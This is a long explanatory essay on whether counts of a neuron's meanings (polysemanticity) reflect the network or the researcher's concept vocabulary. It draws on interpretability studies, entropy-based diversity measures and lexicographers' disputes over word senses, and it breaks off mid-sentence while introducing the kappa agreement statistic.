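# Is neuron polysemanticity a property of the model or of the labeling vocabulary?

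## Polysemantic units and the question of what is being counted

In research on artificial neural networks, a polysemantic unit is a component that responds strongly to several unrelated things, such as the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A monosemantic unit responds to only one thing. The terms come from linguistics, where a polysemous word has several meanings. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea to connectionist work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1981 and notes that neuroscientists usually call it mixed selectivity.

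Polysemantic units are a nuisance to anyone who hopes to understand a network part by part. If every unit stood for one thing, a researcher could write down what each unit stands for and then follow the connections. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, put the difficulty as arithmetic: when a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single connection between them amounts to 25 connections that no one can consider separately. Such units also seem to be common. According to the online essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 produced short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an older language model, and only 5,203 of those explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity. (Some of the remainder may have no readable pattern at all, which is a different failing from having too many.)

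To say that a unit responds to several unrelated things, a researcher has to decide where one thing ends and the next begins, using concepts they already have. So when a researcher reports that a unit has three meanings, it is fair to ask how much of that count reflects the network and how much reflects the researcher's concepts.

### Units, activations and labels

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer is a list of numbers, which the network computes from the numbers in earlier layers. A unit is one entry in such a list, and its activation is the number it takes on a particular input. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a unit has one activation at every token. In most image networks the same calculation runs at every location in the picture, so a researcher can treat either a neuron at one location or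 a channel, which is the set of values that calculation produces across all locations, as the unit.

Researchers assign names to a network's units, which have none of their own. They usually run a large collection of images or sentences through the network, sort these inputs by how strongly they activate a given unit, and examine the ones at the top. If the top ten are all pictures of dogs, they label the unit "dog".

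This method has trouble distinguishing between things that often appear together. A unit whose top images all show dogs might respond to fur, or to the grass that dogs stand on. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a second method meant to separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. The researcher starts with an image of random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, adjusts the pixels to raise it, and repeats. Whatever appears in the finished image is there because it helped raise the activation. However, a single optimized image may show only one of the things that activate the unit. The article's remedy is to produce several images at once, with a penalty for similarity, and then check them against real photographs.

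### The cat-and-car unit

The standard example of polysemanticity is unit 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah and colleagues report that it responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs.

Olah and colleagues reject the idea that the unit detects something cats and cars have in common, because the optimized images contain the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". The two do look alike in one respect. A car seen head-on has two round, shiny things set symmetrically above a horizontal line, and so, loosely, does a cat's face. But if the unit detected only an arrangement of two bright circles, there would be no reason for whiskers or fur to appear in the images, because neither would raise the activation. The images can't settle whether whiskers and car fronts are *unrelated*. A person looking at them has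 to judge that, though in this case few people would dispute that they are.

Their second line of evidence comes from other units in the same network and depends less on looking at pictures. An earlier layer contains a car unit, which the network builds by combining wheels at the bottom of the field of view with windows at the top. In the next layer, the weights spread the car signal over a number of units that mainly respond to dogs, and no clean car unit remains. Because the network had separate car and dog signals before it mixed them, the mixture is hard to blame on a researcher who failed to notice what cars and dogs share.

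The number of meanings unit 55 has depends on the labels used. The 2020 list has three entries: cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. The 2017 article also gives three for the same unit, but they are cats, foxes and cars. Combining the lists gives four entries: cat faces, cat legs, foxes and cars. If "cat" covers both the face and the legs, and the fox is grouped with it as a furry animal, there are two. The unit is the same in every count, and both lists separate the animals from the cars.

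### Polysemanticity and superposition

The glossary in *Zoom In* defines a polysemantic feature as one that responds to multiple unrelated latent variables, meaning underlying properties of the input. The word "unrelated" excludes units such as a dog-head detector that responds to heads facing left and heads facing right, since both fall under one meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives a more formal definition, under which a neuron is polysemantic if inputs for each of two distinct concepts activate it strongly and changing those activations also changes the model's behavior with respect to both concepts. The second condition makes the definition stricter than a reading of top-activating inputs. However, the definition assumes that the two concepts are distinct and gives no procedure for establishing this. The survey allows that a concept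 may lack any natural human description, yet it describes the concepts researchers have observed as ones that appear unrelated from a human perspective.

Polysemanticity is therefore an observation about labels. People often confuse it with superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than its layer has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction, meaning a particular pattern across all the units of the layer. A layer of 100 units has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Features stored this way interfere with one another, but the interference may be tolerable if few are present at any one time, as it is in small artificial networks that researchers have built to study the effect. When there are more features than units, some units must take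 part in several features, so superposition would explain why polysemantic units exist.

The inference does not run backwards. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a two-unit example. Let the first unit carry feature *f*₁ and the second carry *f*₂. Both units are monosemantic. Now rotate the arrangement by 45 degrees, so that the activations become

*a*₁ = (*f*₁ − *f*₂)/√2 and *a*₂ = (*f*₁ + *f*₂)/√2.

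Each unit now varies with both features. There is still no superposition, because there are only two features in two dimensions and their directions remain at right angles. Adding the two activations and dividing by √2 recovers *f*₁ exactly. Shi and colleagues therefore call polysemantic responses a property of the coordinate system.

Units can also become polysemantic by accident. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others on networks with enough units to give each feature its own. The random initial weights sometimes tie two features to the same unit, and training can then preserve the tie.

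A third case, from the essay on superposition, bears most directly on counting. Suppose a small network must multiply two independent numbers, *x* and *y*. Its units can only add, scale and cut off negative values, so a convenient route is the identity

*xy* = ¼(*x* + *y*)² − ¼(*x* − *y*)²,

with a few units approximating each square. A unit that helps with the first square is active when *x* + *y* is large. A researcher who varies one number at a time will find that the unit responds to large *x* and also to large *y*, two independent quantities, and will write down two meanings. A researcher who thinks in sums will write down one. The essay's author grants that this may be "a matter of perspective", with *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* as the natural features, and admits in a footnote to knowing no good definition of "feature" anywhere in the literature.

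It is unknown how much each source contributes to polysemanticity in real networks. The same author suspects that superposition accounts for a substantial part, and doubts that cases like the multiplication network explain the more blatant mixtures in language models. Shi and colleagues say that no one has measured the relative contributions in a trained model, and they add, "A collection of neuron labels establishes neither count nor geometry." *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) says the word "polysemantic" can be applied with confidence when the input features are independent and do not interact in the process that generates the data. Researchers can ensure this when they make the data themselves, but it is not guaranteed for photographs and web pages.

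Many researchers have responded by looking for better components than individual units. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a long list. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) uses lists 32 times as long as the layer. For each token, its SAE keeps only the highest-scoring entries, sets all others to zero, and reconstructs the original activations from what is left. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction. Without the limit on active entries, the SAE could copy the layer. The entries, called latents, tend to be easier to label than units are, but Solinsky and Pakhomov write that whether an SAE has found the real "semantic atoms" of a model is a matter of subjective human judgment. The latents also depend on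 the length of the list, which the researcher chooses.

### Four inputs to one number

The statement "this unit has three meanings" leaves out most of what the count depends on, though it sounds like "this molecule has three atoms". A full statement would name the unit, the test inputs, the concept inventory (the set of concepts available as labels) and the rule for deciding when an activation is large enough to count as a response.

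The choice of unit matters because, as the rotation example showed, the same information can sit in clean units or mixed ones. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) compared single neurons in the final layer of the language model BERT with random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all the neurons. Two annotators read ten top-activating sentences at a time and looked for a shared pattern. Both found one for 20 of 25 neurons and 27 of 33 random directions, but for only 4 of 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences. In that layer, then, top-activating sentences give no reason to think a neuron is a better unit to count than an arbitrary mixture.

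The same experiment shows that the meaning a neuron appears to have depends on the test inputs. Among Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and often began with a date. In novels, they differed from both. Across four collections of text, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Anyone using only one collection would have been inclined to report a single meaning.

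Test inputs and inventory often change together, because each labeled dataset has its own list of concepts. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) compares the labels that the same neurons receive from two image datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. One neuron is labeled "pool table" using ADE20k and "airplane" using Pascal; another is labeled "bathtub" and "cat". The scores measure how well the region where the neuron is active overlaps the region that the concept occupies, with 1 as a perfect match. For the first neuron, "pool table" scores 0.135 on ADE20k and 0.002 on Pascal, while "airplane" scores zero on ADE20k and 0.079 on Pascal. None of these is a close fit. Each label is just the best match available, so it depends as much on the list of concepts as on the neuron.

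Gupta and Kumar (2025) tested the effect of the inventory by itself in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*. Part of their score uses a model that matches images to text to judge how distinctly each group of a unit's top-activating image patches can be named. When they replaced the text half of that model and scored 200 neurons again, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. They conclude that semantic distinctness is relative to the conceptual ontology of the language model in use. For language data, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) point out in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* that a unit active for both "lender" and "riverside" may be responding to the word "bank". Whether that counts as one meaning or two depends on whether the inventory includes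 words as well as their meanings.

That leaves the response rule. Gupta and Kumar normally keep the 50 most activating patches for each unit. Keeping 10 instead gave a ranking of units that correlated at about 0.21 with the original, and keeping 40 raised this only to 0.42. They also warn that a rule based on the top patches may miss meanings that appear at moderate activation. Such meanings do seem to exist. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that in most of the polysemantic GPT-2 neurons it examined, different concepts had different average activations with limited overlap. A researcher who looks only at the highest activations would then tend to see the concept with the highest average and miss the others. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) attributes part of what Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT to looking only at highly activating inputs.

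Published averages are hard to compare. According to the essay on superposition, Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. Bolukbasi and colleagues found 2.5 for BERT. These figures don't show that BERT's neurons are less polysemantic, because the two studies used different networks, different texts and different people to decide what counted as a pattern.

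### Three positions

One can react to this in at least three ways.

On the first view, the count is a fact about the network, and the problems described above are measurement errors. Poor test inputs hide some meanings and a poor inventory mislabels others, but unit 55 has a correct count, and better methods will approach it. The whiskers in the optimized images and the car signal in the weights both support this view, since neither looks like something a list of labels could have produced. If the view is correct, counts should stabilize as test inputs become broader and inventories improve.

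The second view holds that the number of meanings a unit has results from the researcher's inventory of concepts. The multiplication network is the best case for this view, because a unit there has one meaning or two depending on whether the researcher has the concept of a sum. Defenders can go further and coin a word for "cat face, cat leg or car front", which would give unit 55 a single meaning. Critics can reply that the word is silly and no one would use it. That may be so, but they then need to explain what makes some concepts proper and others silly, and if they appeal only to human habit, they have conceded the second view.

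The third view is that the count is a relation between the network and an inventory of concepts, and that parts of it may survive a change of inventory. Speed is relative in a similar way. A boat has one speed relative to the water and another relative to the shore, and both are real, but it has no speed without some such reference. The difference in velocity between two boats is the same in either reference. Likewise, the number three might mean little by itself, while the gap between the animals and the cars, or the fact that one unit is more mixed than another, might persist under every reasonable list of concepts. Whether anything does persist is an empirical question, and answering it requires deliberately changing the inventory.

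## How splitting or merging concepts changes a unit's count

Once a unit's count has an exact definition, algebra shows how it must change when someone splits one concept in the inventory into several or merges several into one. The arguments below are derived this way, not from experiments. They hold for any unit in any network, so they can't show how often real units behave like the ones in the examples.

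People who measure polysemanticity know that a unit's count depends on the vocabulary. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to both cats and dogs, which is monosemantic at the level of mammals and polysemantic at the level of species. A finer vocabulary raises this unit's count, but changing the vocabulary can also change which of two units counts as more polysemantic.

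### Two ways to count

Suppose an inventory partitions the test inputs, meaning that every input falls under exactly one concept. Concepts in real inventories can overlap, since a picture of a dog may also be a picture of grass, but treating each combination ("dog with grass", "dog without grass") as a separate concept turns an overlapping inventory into a partition. Refining an inventory means replacing a concept with narrower ones that together cover the same inputs, and merging is the reverse.

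Next, we fix a rule for which activations are strong and calculate the share of a unit's strong activations that falls under each concept. These shares, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, sum to 1 and form the unit's response profile. The simple count is the number of concepts with a share above zero.

The simple count gives a concept with 1% of the responses the same weight as one with 90%. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, a mathematics book about measuring biological diversity, points out the same weakness in counts of species. There are eight species of great ape, but 99.99% of all great apes are human, so in effect there is only one. The remedy starts from Shannon entropy,

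*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …),

which is zero when one concept has the whole share and largest when all shares are equal. The effective count is *e* raised to the power *H*. It equals *n* when *n* concepts have equal shares. For shares of 90%, 5% and 5% it is about 1.5, where the simple count is 3.

Entropy alone would be a poor count. Leinster shows that if a group of islands loses half of its 64 equally common species, entropy falls by only a sixth. The effective count falls by half, from 64 to 32.

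Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) use a score of this kind, "label entropy", in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*. For each latent of an SAE, they take the pictures that most activate it, add up its activation under each label in ImageNet (a large collection of labeled photographs), convert the totals into shares and calculate the entropy of those shares. A score of zero means that all the pictures have the same label.

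### Splitting cannot lower either count

Splitting a concept into narrower ones either raises a unit's simple count or leaves it the same. If the unit responded to the original concept, the inputs that activated it now fall under the narrower concepts, so at least one of them has a share above zero. If the original concept had no share, neither do the narrower ones.

The same is true of a rule that compares the unit's average activation over a concept with a fixed cutoff. The average over all dogs is a weighted average of the breed averages, so if it exceeds the cutoff, at least one breed's average does too.

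For the effective count, the argument uses the chain rule for entropy:

*H*(fine) = *H*(coarse) + *H*(fine given coarse).

The last term is the average entropy of the unit's responses among the narrower parts of each coarse concept, weighted by the coarse concept's share. Entropy is never negative, so *H*(fine) is at least as large as *H*(coarse). *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss* (Baez, Fritz and Leinster, 2011) gives a formula for the difference between the two entropies. It is the sum of *p* ln(*q*/*p*) over all the narrow concepts, where *p* is the narrow concept's share and *q* is the share of the coarse concept containing it. A part can't be larger than the whole, so *q*/*p* is at least 1 and no term is negative.

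When the chain rule is written in terms of effective counts, the fine count equals the coarse count times a weighted geometric mean of the effective counts inside each coarse concept. In Leinster's example, a community has two equally common genera, one containing 45 equally common species and the other 5. The community has 50 species, but the effective number is 2 × √45 × √5 = 30.

The multiplier is exactly 1 when all the unit's responses within each broad concept fall under a single narrower one. Splitting "cutlery" therefore doesn't change the count for a unit that responds only to forks or doesn't respond to cutlery at all.

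Repeated merging eventually leaves one concept, "thing", which covers every input. Every unit that responds at all then has a count of 1, so every network is perfectly monosemantic. Repeated splitting eventually makes each input its own concept. The simple count is then the number of inputs that strongly activate the unit, and nearly every unit is polysemantic. If the response rule keeps the 50 most activating patches for each unit, as Gupta and Kumar's normally does, every unit scores exactly 50. Under that rule, the simple count can't distinguish between units at either extreme.

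Inventories used in practice fall between these extremes, and often divide some subjects more finely than others. Lim and colleagues note that a latent for dogs in general may have high label entropy because ImageNet labels each breed separately. A latent for the color blue may also have high entropy, because blue things have many different labels. To distinguish these cases, they add a second statistic that measures how far apart the labels are in ImageNet's hierarchy, where dog breeds are close together. This is sensible, but it leaves part of the decision to whoever built the hierarchy.

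### Two units that change places

Splitting a concept changes the count only for units that respond to more than one part of it. The choice of inventory can therefore change how units' counts compare, unlike a switch from feet to inches, which multiplies every measurement by the same factor.

Suppose two invented units are tested on pictures that show only knives, forks, spoons, dice and pages of poetry. Unit A responds equally to knives, forks and spoons, and unit B responds equally to dice and poetry. Because all the shares are equal, each unit's simple and effective counts agree, so one number per unit is enough.

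| Inventory | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Thing | 1 | 1 |
| Cutlery, games, literature | 1 | 2 |
| Knife, fork, spoon, die, poem | 3 | 2 |
| Knife, fork, spoon, red die, white die, sonnet, haiku | 3 | 4 |

Unit A responds to knives, forks and spoons, and unit B responds to dice and poems. B is more polysemantic when the concepts are cutlery, games and literature, but A is more polysemantic when they are split into knives, forks, spoons, dice and poems. By the chain rule, splitting multiplies a unit's count by the number of narrower concepts it responds to within each broad one, so A's count goes from 1 to 1 × 3 = 3, while B's stays at 2 × 1 = 2.

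The counts can't establish that cutlery is one concept. Most people will assume it is, and so feel that B is the more mixed unit and that the third row is wrong. They may be right. One could also object that the third inventory is lopsided, since it divides cutlery but leaves games and literature whole. The last row divides those too, and B again has the higher count, assuming it responds equally to all four parts. Splitting the cutlery by size would give A a count of 6. This splitting could continue indefinitely, and anyone who wants it done evenly needs a way to tell when two concepts are equally broad.

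The formal definition in the survey by Barez and colleagues doesn't determine whether to split or merge concepts, because it assumes that they are already distinct. Under this definition, the same evidence can make unit A polysemantic if the inventory has "fork" and "spoon", but not if it has only "cutlery".

Rescaling the scores, for example by taking logarithms or dividing by a maximum, would not make the rankings agree either. Rescaling keeps higher scores above lower ones, so B would still score above A in one inventory and below it in another, even if each inventory were rescaled differently.

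A common choice is to divide entropy by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of concepts in the inventory. From the second row of the table to the third, A's score rises from 0 to 0.68 and B's falls from 0.63 to 0.43, so their order still reverses. B's score falls by about a third even though B never responds to the only concept that was split.

In *CoE* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one model describes the image patches that most activate a channel, and a second model removes descriptions it classifies as redundant. The score is the entropy of the remaining descriptions divided by the logarithm of that channel's own number of descriptions, so it measures only how even their shares are, not how many there are. On the third row of the table, A and B would both get the maximum score of 1. *CoE* reduces this problem by padding short lists with extra entries until they are at least as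 long as the number of patches.

They also report a plain average of 13 concepts per channel in the image classifier ResNet152. That figure depends on how readily the second model merges two descriptions. It may also depend on the instructions, which list 13 kinds of property to look for, such as color, texture and shape, though the matching numbers could be a coincidence.

Reversals like that of A and B do occur in real data, though the clearest case here concerns butterflies. Leinster reproduces a count of butterflies from two levels of a rain forest in Ecuador, 196 of them from the canopy and 82 from the understorey below. From these figures, the effective number of species is 4.67 in the canopy and 3.79 in the understorey. If one merges the species into genera, the canopy falls to 2.41 and the understorey only to 2.70. The canopy loses more because 142 of its butterflies belong to three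 species of a single genus. (Leinster treats species of the same genus as half alike instead of merging them, and the understorey comes out ahead for most versions of the measure there as well.)

Dravid and colleagues deliberately avoid absolute counts and rely on comparisons. They study "Rosetta Neurons", units whose activation patterns recur in independently trained networks, and find that these become more selective in larger networks while the other units do not. For image networks, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each unit and asked whether a single feature explained them all. The gap between the two groups stayed roughly the same when they varied the number of images from 2 to 50.

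That is good evidence that the gap doesn't depend on how many images the judge sees, but it doesn't test whether the gap depends on granularity. The instructions allowed an abstract, high-level concept to count as a single feature, which favors a coarse inventory. With a finer one, fewer units in both groups would pass, and the gap would persist only if the Rosetta Neurons didn't lose far more than the rest. An average over hundreds of units is probably less sensitive to granularity than a comparison of A with B, because splits that affect some units more than others may cancel out, though the definitions don't guarantee this.

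### When a finer inventory lowers the count

So far, the simple count has included every concept with a share above zero, so a handful of odd or mislabeled images would give a unit an extra meaning. One precaution is to ignore any concept below some minimum share, say 20%. With that rule, splitting a concept can lower the count.

Suppose a unit gives 30% of its responses to dogs and 70% to cars. Both concepts pass the threshold, so the unit has two meanings. If dogs are then divided into thirty breeds, each with 1% of the responses, only cars pass and the unit counts as monosemantic. But its effective count rises from about 1.8 to about 5.1. Two researchers who made this same change could therefore correctly report opposite results, one that the unit became less polysemantic and the other that it became more so, because they used different counts.

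The threshold count can also rise or fall as concepts are split. Unit A scores 1 when the inventory has "cutlery" and 3 when it has knives, forks and spoons. If each of those is divided equally into large and small, A's responses fall under six concepts with about 17% each. None reaches the 20% threshold, so A scores 0. No unit can score more than 5, because at most five concepts can each have 20% of its responses. If a study found less polysemanticity after switching to a richer vocabulary, a reader would need to know whether it used a threshold before drawing any conclusion about the network.

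A cutoff based on ranking can behave the same way. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* calls a neuron polysemantic if it is among the most salient 30% for more than one concept, where the concepts are the dataset's labels. A neuron can therefore have at most two meanings on IMDB, a set of film reviews with two labels, and at most fourteen on DBPedia, which sorts articles into fourteen categories. In GPT-2, the salient neurons for the two IMDB labels overlapped by more than 60%.

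Under such a rule, splitting a concept can lower a general neuron's count because specialists may outrank it on each narrower concept. Suppose a layer has ten neurons, the test set has three equally common breeds of dog, and salience means average activation. One neuron has an activation of 1 for every breed. The other nine are specialists, three per breed, each with an activation of 2 for its own breed and 0 for the others. Over all dogs, the general neuron averages 1 and each specialist averages ⅔, so the general neuron ranks first for "dog". For any single breed, three specialists rank above it and fill the top 30%. Splitting "dog" into breeds therefore reduces the general neuron's count from 1 to 0.

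### What a change of inventory leaves alone

None of these operations changes the network. Unit A's activation on a given picture of a fork is the same whether the researcher labels the picture "fork", "cutlery" or "thing". The ranking of pictures by activation is also unchanged, and the unit still responds to forks and not to dice.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for neurons that detect passive verbs in a language model. One neuron activated on every passive verb in the data, but also on neighboring prepositions and some past participles. The paper explains that a neuron with no misses and many extra responses may be polysemantic, or may represent something more general than the concept being tested. The list of words that activate the neuron is the same in either case, so it doesn't settle how many concepts the neuron represents.

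A response profile for a fine inventory also contains more information than the count derived from it. The shares for knives, forks and spoons can be added to get the share for cutlery, but they can't be recovered from that total. If researchers publish the finest profile they have, others can compute the count for any coarser inventory. *TopK Language Models* (2025) takes a small step toward this by giving each neuron two entropy scores, one over individual tokens and one based on how similar the tokens are in meaning.

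This only helps when one inventory refines the other, and in many pairs neither does. Sorting the same pictures by color would separate red dice from white ones but might put a red die with a red-handled knife. Moving from objects to colors can therefore raise or lower a unit's count. The only guarantee is that an inventory of combinations, such as "red die" and "red knife", gives a simple or effective count at least as high as either original inventory does.

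A few comparisons between units hold under every inventory. If every input that strongly activates unit D also strongly activates unit C, then C's simple count is never lower than D's, because any concept with a response from D also has one from C. Without that condition, there is no guarantee. Suppose D responds to several inputs, one of which leaves C inactive. If an inventory puts that input in one concept and everything else in another, D's count is 2 and C's is 1. Even when the condition holds, C's effective count may be lower than D's, because C's additional responses may all fall under one concept and make its profile more lopsided.

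The guarantee is narrow, and the inventory that breaks it is odd because it puts one picture in one concept and everything else in the other. Someone who thinks unit 55 has a correct number of meanings can dismiss such inventories as contrived. They can accept every derivation above and still hold that one partition of the inputs is the right one, but they then need a reason to prefer that partition, which the counts don't provide.

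## Word senses: counts that depend on the dictionary and on annotators

Lexicographers face the same difficulty when they write a dictionary entry. They collect many uses of a word and sort them into senses, much as a researcher sorts a unit's inputs into concepts. The resulting list of senses is a concept inventory for that word. People were arguing about such inventories long before neural networks existed. They have also repeatedly given several people the same sentences and the same list of senses to see whether they choose the same sense for each sentence.

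### "Knife" in two dictionaries

The 1995 edition of the Collins COBUILD dictionary gives "knife" two senses, one for the weapon and one for the cutlery. The *Longman Dictionary of Contemporary English* of the same year gives it one, which covers anything with a blade. *I don't believe in word senses* (Kilgarriff 2008, first published in 1997) presents this example along with the linguist Alan Cruse's argument that the truth lies somewhere between the two. Bladed objects form a coherent category, which favors one sense, but a dinner guest with a penknife and no table knife can reasonably say "I haven't got a knife", which favors two.

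Dictionaries often disagree about how many senses a word has. The Cambridge Learner's Dictionary has a sense of "say" defined as "to speak words". *Coarse-Grained Sense Inventories Based on Semantic Matching between English Dictionaries* (Kikuchi, Ono et al., 2024) matches it to two senses in WordNet, "utter aloud" and "express in words". WordNet, a free database of English words used in most research on word senses, divides meanings finely. For a sample of 100 words with several meanings, *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman et al., 2026) reports an average of 3.24 groups of senses per word in five professional dictionaries and 4.44 senses in WordNet.

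Even a single publisher's dictionaries may differ in how many senses they give a word. Ide and Wilks, in *Making Sense About Sense*, point out that Oxford University Press sells its main English dictionary in at least four sizes, and that most words have fewer senses in the smaller ones. The smaller dictionaries sometimes divide up a word differently, not just more coarsely.

Lexicographers call colleagues who prefer a few broad senses "lumpers" and those who prefer many narrow ones "splitters". One proposal for taking the decision away from both is to count only the distinctions that other languages mark with separate words. Ide and Wilks think this is the most promising source of a sense inventory for language technology, but they note that Estonian and Romanian have a special word for the back of the head, where English speakers just say "head". It is unclear whether "head" should therefore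 have an extra sense in English. Someone still has to decide which languages to compare and how many of them must draw a distinction before it counts.

### The crossed-readings test

Linguists have looked for tests that would show, without a dictionary, whether a word has two meanings or one general meaning. Kilgarriff describes one of the more successful tests. In "Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes," both women may have brought a fish, or both may have brought a medieval weapon, but the sentence can't mean that one brought a fish and the other a weapon, so "pike" is ambiguous. In "Tom raised his hand and so did Dick," Tom may have raised his left hand and Dick his right, so "hand" has one general meaning that doesn't specify left or right.

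So far the test has only given the answers everyone expected. A harder case is "Ellen bought some beans, and so did Harry." English speakers may well hesitate over whether this can mean that Ellen bought bean plants for the garden and Harry bought beans to eat. Kilgarriff chose "bean" because lexicographers working on different learners' dictionaries had divided its meanings differently, and he found little if any evidence that the test settles such cases.

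He gives three reasons. One is that the test requires both uses to fit into the same sentence. "Eat" can take an object, as in "John ate the apple", or do without one, as in "John ate". A sentence that combines the two is ungrammatical whatever "eat" means, so the test provides no evidence about its meaning. Where a sentence is possible, the result depends partly on the investigator's ingenuity, because someone who works harder at inventing a context is more likely to find one where the crossed reading sounds acceptable.

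Another reason is that listeners can notice that a sentence sounds odd without being able to tell why. "The newspaper costs 25p and sacked all its staff" sounds odd, probably because of how the listener fits the whole sentence together rather than because "newspaper" has two meanings, a copy and a company. If every such oddity required another meaning, the list of meanings would grow without end, because people can use "newspaper" to refer to many kinds of thing. The same explanation is then hard to rule out for words that lie between "newspaper" and "bank", since nobody can inspect the stage at which a listener has chosen word meanings but not yet interpreted the sentence.

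Kilgarriff's last reason is that the results may not be stable. The same person may accept a crossed reading in one sentence and reject it in another, and two people may disagree about the same sentence. Preliminary investigations suggested that this happens often, but he found no careful study of it.

Psychologists have looked for evidence of word senses by timing how quickly people recognize related words, without asking them to count senses. After hearing "doctor", people are quicker to recognize "nurse" as a word. After hearing "bank" alone, they are quicker with both "river" and "money", but if the context favors one meaning, the advantage for the other disappears within about a fifth of a second. This pattern might have served as a test for ambiguity. In an experiment that Kilgarriff describes, John Williams tried it with adjectives such as "firm", which can mean solid or strict. People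 were still quicker with words related to "solid" when the sentence called for "strict", but they were no quicker with words related to "strict" when it called for "solid". This asymmetry is a fact about how people process "firm", but it doesn't translate into either one sense or two.

### Kilgarriff's argument

Since the tests fail, Kilgarriff turns to what lexicographers do. They begin with a concordance, a list of a word's occurrences in a large collection of texts, each with a line of context. They sort the lines into clusters whose members have much in common with one another and little with the rest. Then they try to work out why the lines in each cluster belong together, moving lines between clusters as needed, and condense the result into definitions.

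A lexicographer may therefore form a cluster before working out the reasons for it. Kilgarriff calls the lexicographer's account of those reasons a fallible, after-the-fact attempt to make the criteria explicit. Still, under this procedure, two uses share a sense in a particular dictionary if and only if its lexicographer would have put them in the same cluster. No such condition exists for senses in general, because another lexicographer might have sorted the same lines differently.

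Kilgarriff's rule is that a cluster of uses becomes a dictionary sense if it is frequent enough and if readers could not easily predict it from the word's other uses. He tests this on the 715 examples of "handbag" in the British National Corpus, a large collection of texts in British English. About 97% of them were ordinary bags. Among the rest were handbags as weapons, often Margaret Thatcher's, and a football manager's remark that a scuffle was "handbags at 10 paces". In music journalism, "handbag" was briefly the name of a genre, after the young women who danced around their bags at discos. A reader who knew only the ordinary sense couldn't predict the genre, so it meets the second criterion, but general dictionaries omit it because it is too rare.

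Lexicographers set both thresholds for each dictionary, and a sense's frequency also depends on the texts the dictionary covers. Kilgarriff notes that a dictionary of 1990s music journalism would have included the genre. A minimum share can likewise remove a rare concept from a unit's count.

What counts as "much in common" also depends on why someone is sorting the uses. A translation program needs to separate uses that require different words in the other language and can ignore the rest. A dictionary for learners needs to separate uses that would confuse a learner. Kilgarriff concludes that word senses exist, and can be counted, only relative to a task. The uses are the basic objects, and senses are groupings that people make for a purpose.

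The argument supports part of this strong conclusion better than the rest. It shows that lexicographers with different aims produce different lists of senses, and that nobody has a task-free test to choose between them, but not that the uses have no structure before anyone sorts them. To sort the lines, a lexicographer has to assume that some are more alike than others. Kilgarriff says that a word is ambiguous when its uses fall into two entirely distinct clusters. He calls "pike" a limiting case, because almost anyone who cares about a sentence containing "pike" will care whether it refers to a fish or a weapon. He explains this by saying that nearly all purposes require the distinction. One could just as well say that they require it because fish and weapons are so different.

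### Uses that fit two senses, or neither

Hanks (2000), in *Do Word Meanings Exist?*, expresses similar doubts after more than 30 years of writing and editing definitions. He objects to the checklist, the numbered list of senses from which a reader is supposed to pick one.

A single use of a word can combine two of its senses. The verb "check" can mean to inspect, as when an accountant checks figures, or to stop, as when an army checks an enemy's advance. Hanks found a sentence about European institutions that were mainly advisory, "with very little checking power". The institutions had little power to inspect or to stop anything, and an ordinary reader has no reason to choose between the two senses. The same is true of "checks and balances". Assigning such a use to either sense alone gets it half wrong, and adding a third sense for "inspect and stop" would hide its connection with the other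 two.

Some uses of "bank" don't fit neatly into either its financial or its riverside sense. A blood bank keeps something safe but involves no money, and a bank of lights is neither land nor beside a river. Hanks suggests replacing the numbered senses with lists of components. For the riverside sense, these would be that a bank is land, slopes, is long, is elevated and lies beside water. All are typical, but none is necessary, since there are banks of snow, banks around small ponds, and grassy banks beside roads. A particular use involves only some of the components. If someone sits on a bank among the bulrushes, the slope hardly matters, but it becomes relevant if they slide into the water.

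Hanks answers the question in his title, "Do Word Meanings Exist?", with "Yes, but". He argues that a word outside any context has a potential for meaning, which the number of senses in a dictionary summarizes poorly. Kilgarriff's objection is different. He argues that a word's uses can be partitioned in many ways and that the
 choice between them has to depend on a purpose. If Hanks is right, some words have no good partition, because a single use may fit two senses or neither.

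### Measuring agreement

Researchers can test which lists of senses people apply consistently without deciding which list is right. Several annotators read the same sentences and independently choose a sense for the word in each one. The researchers then calculate how often the annotators agree.

The raw percentage is hard to interpret because people will sometimes agree by luck, especially if the list is short or one sense is much more common than the others. Kappa is a correction for this. If *A* is the observed rate of agreement and *C* is the rate expected by chance, then

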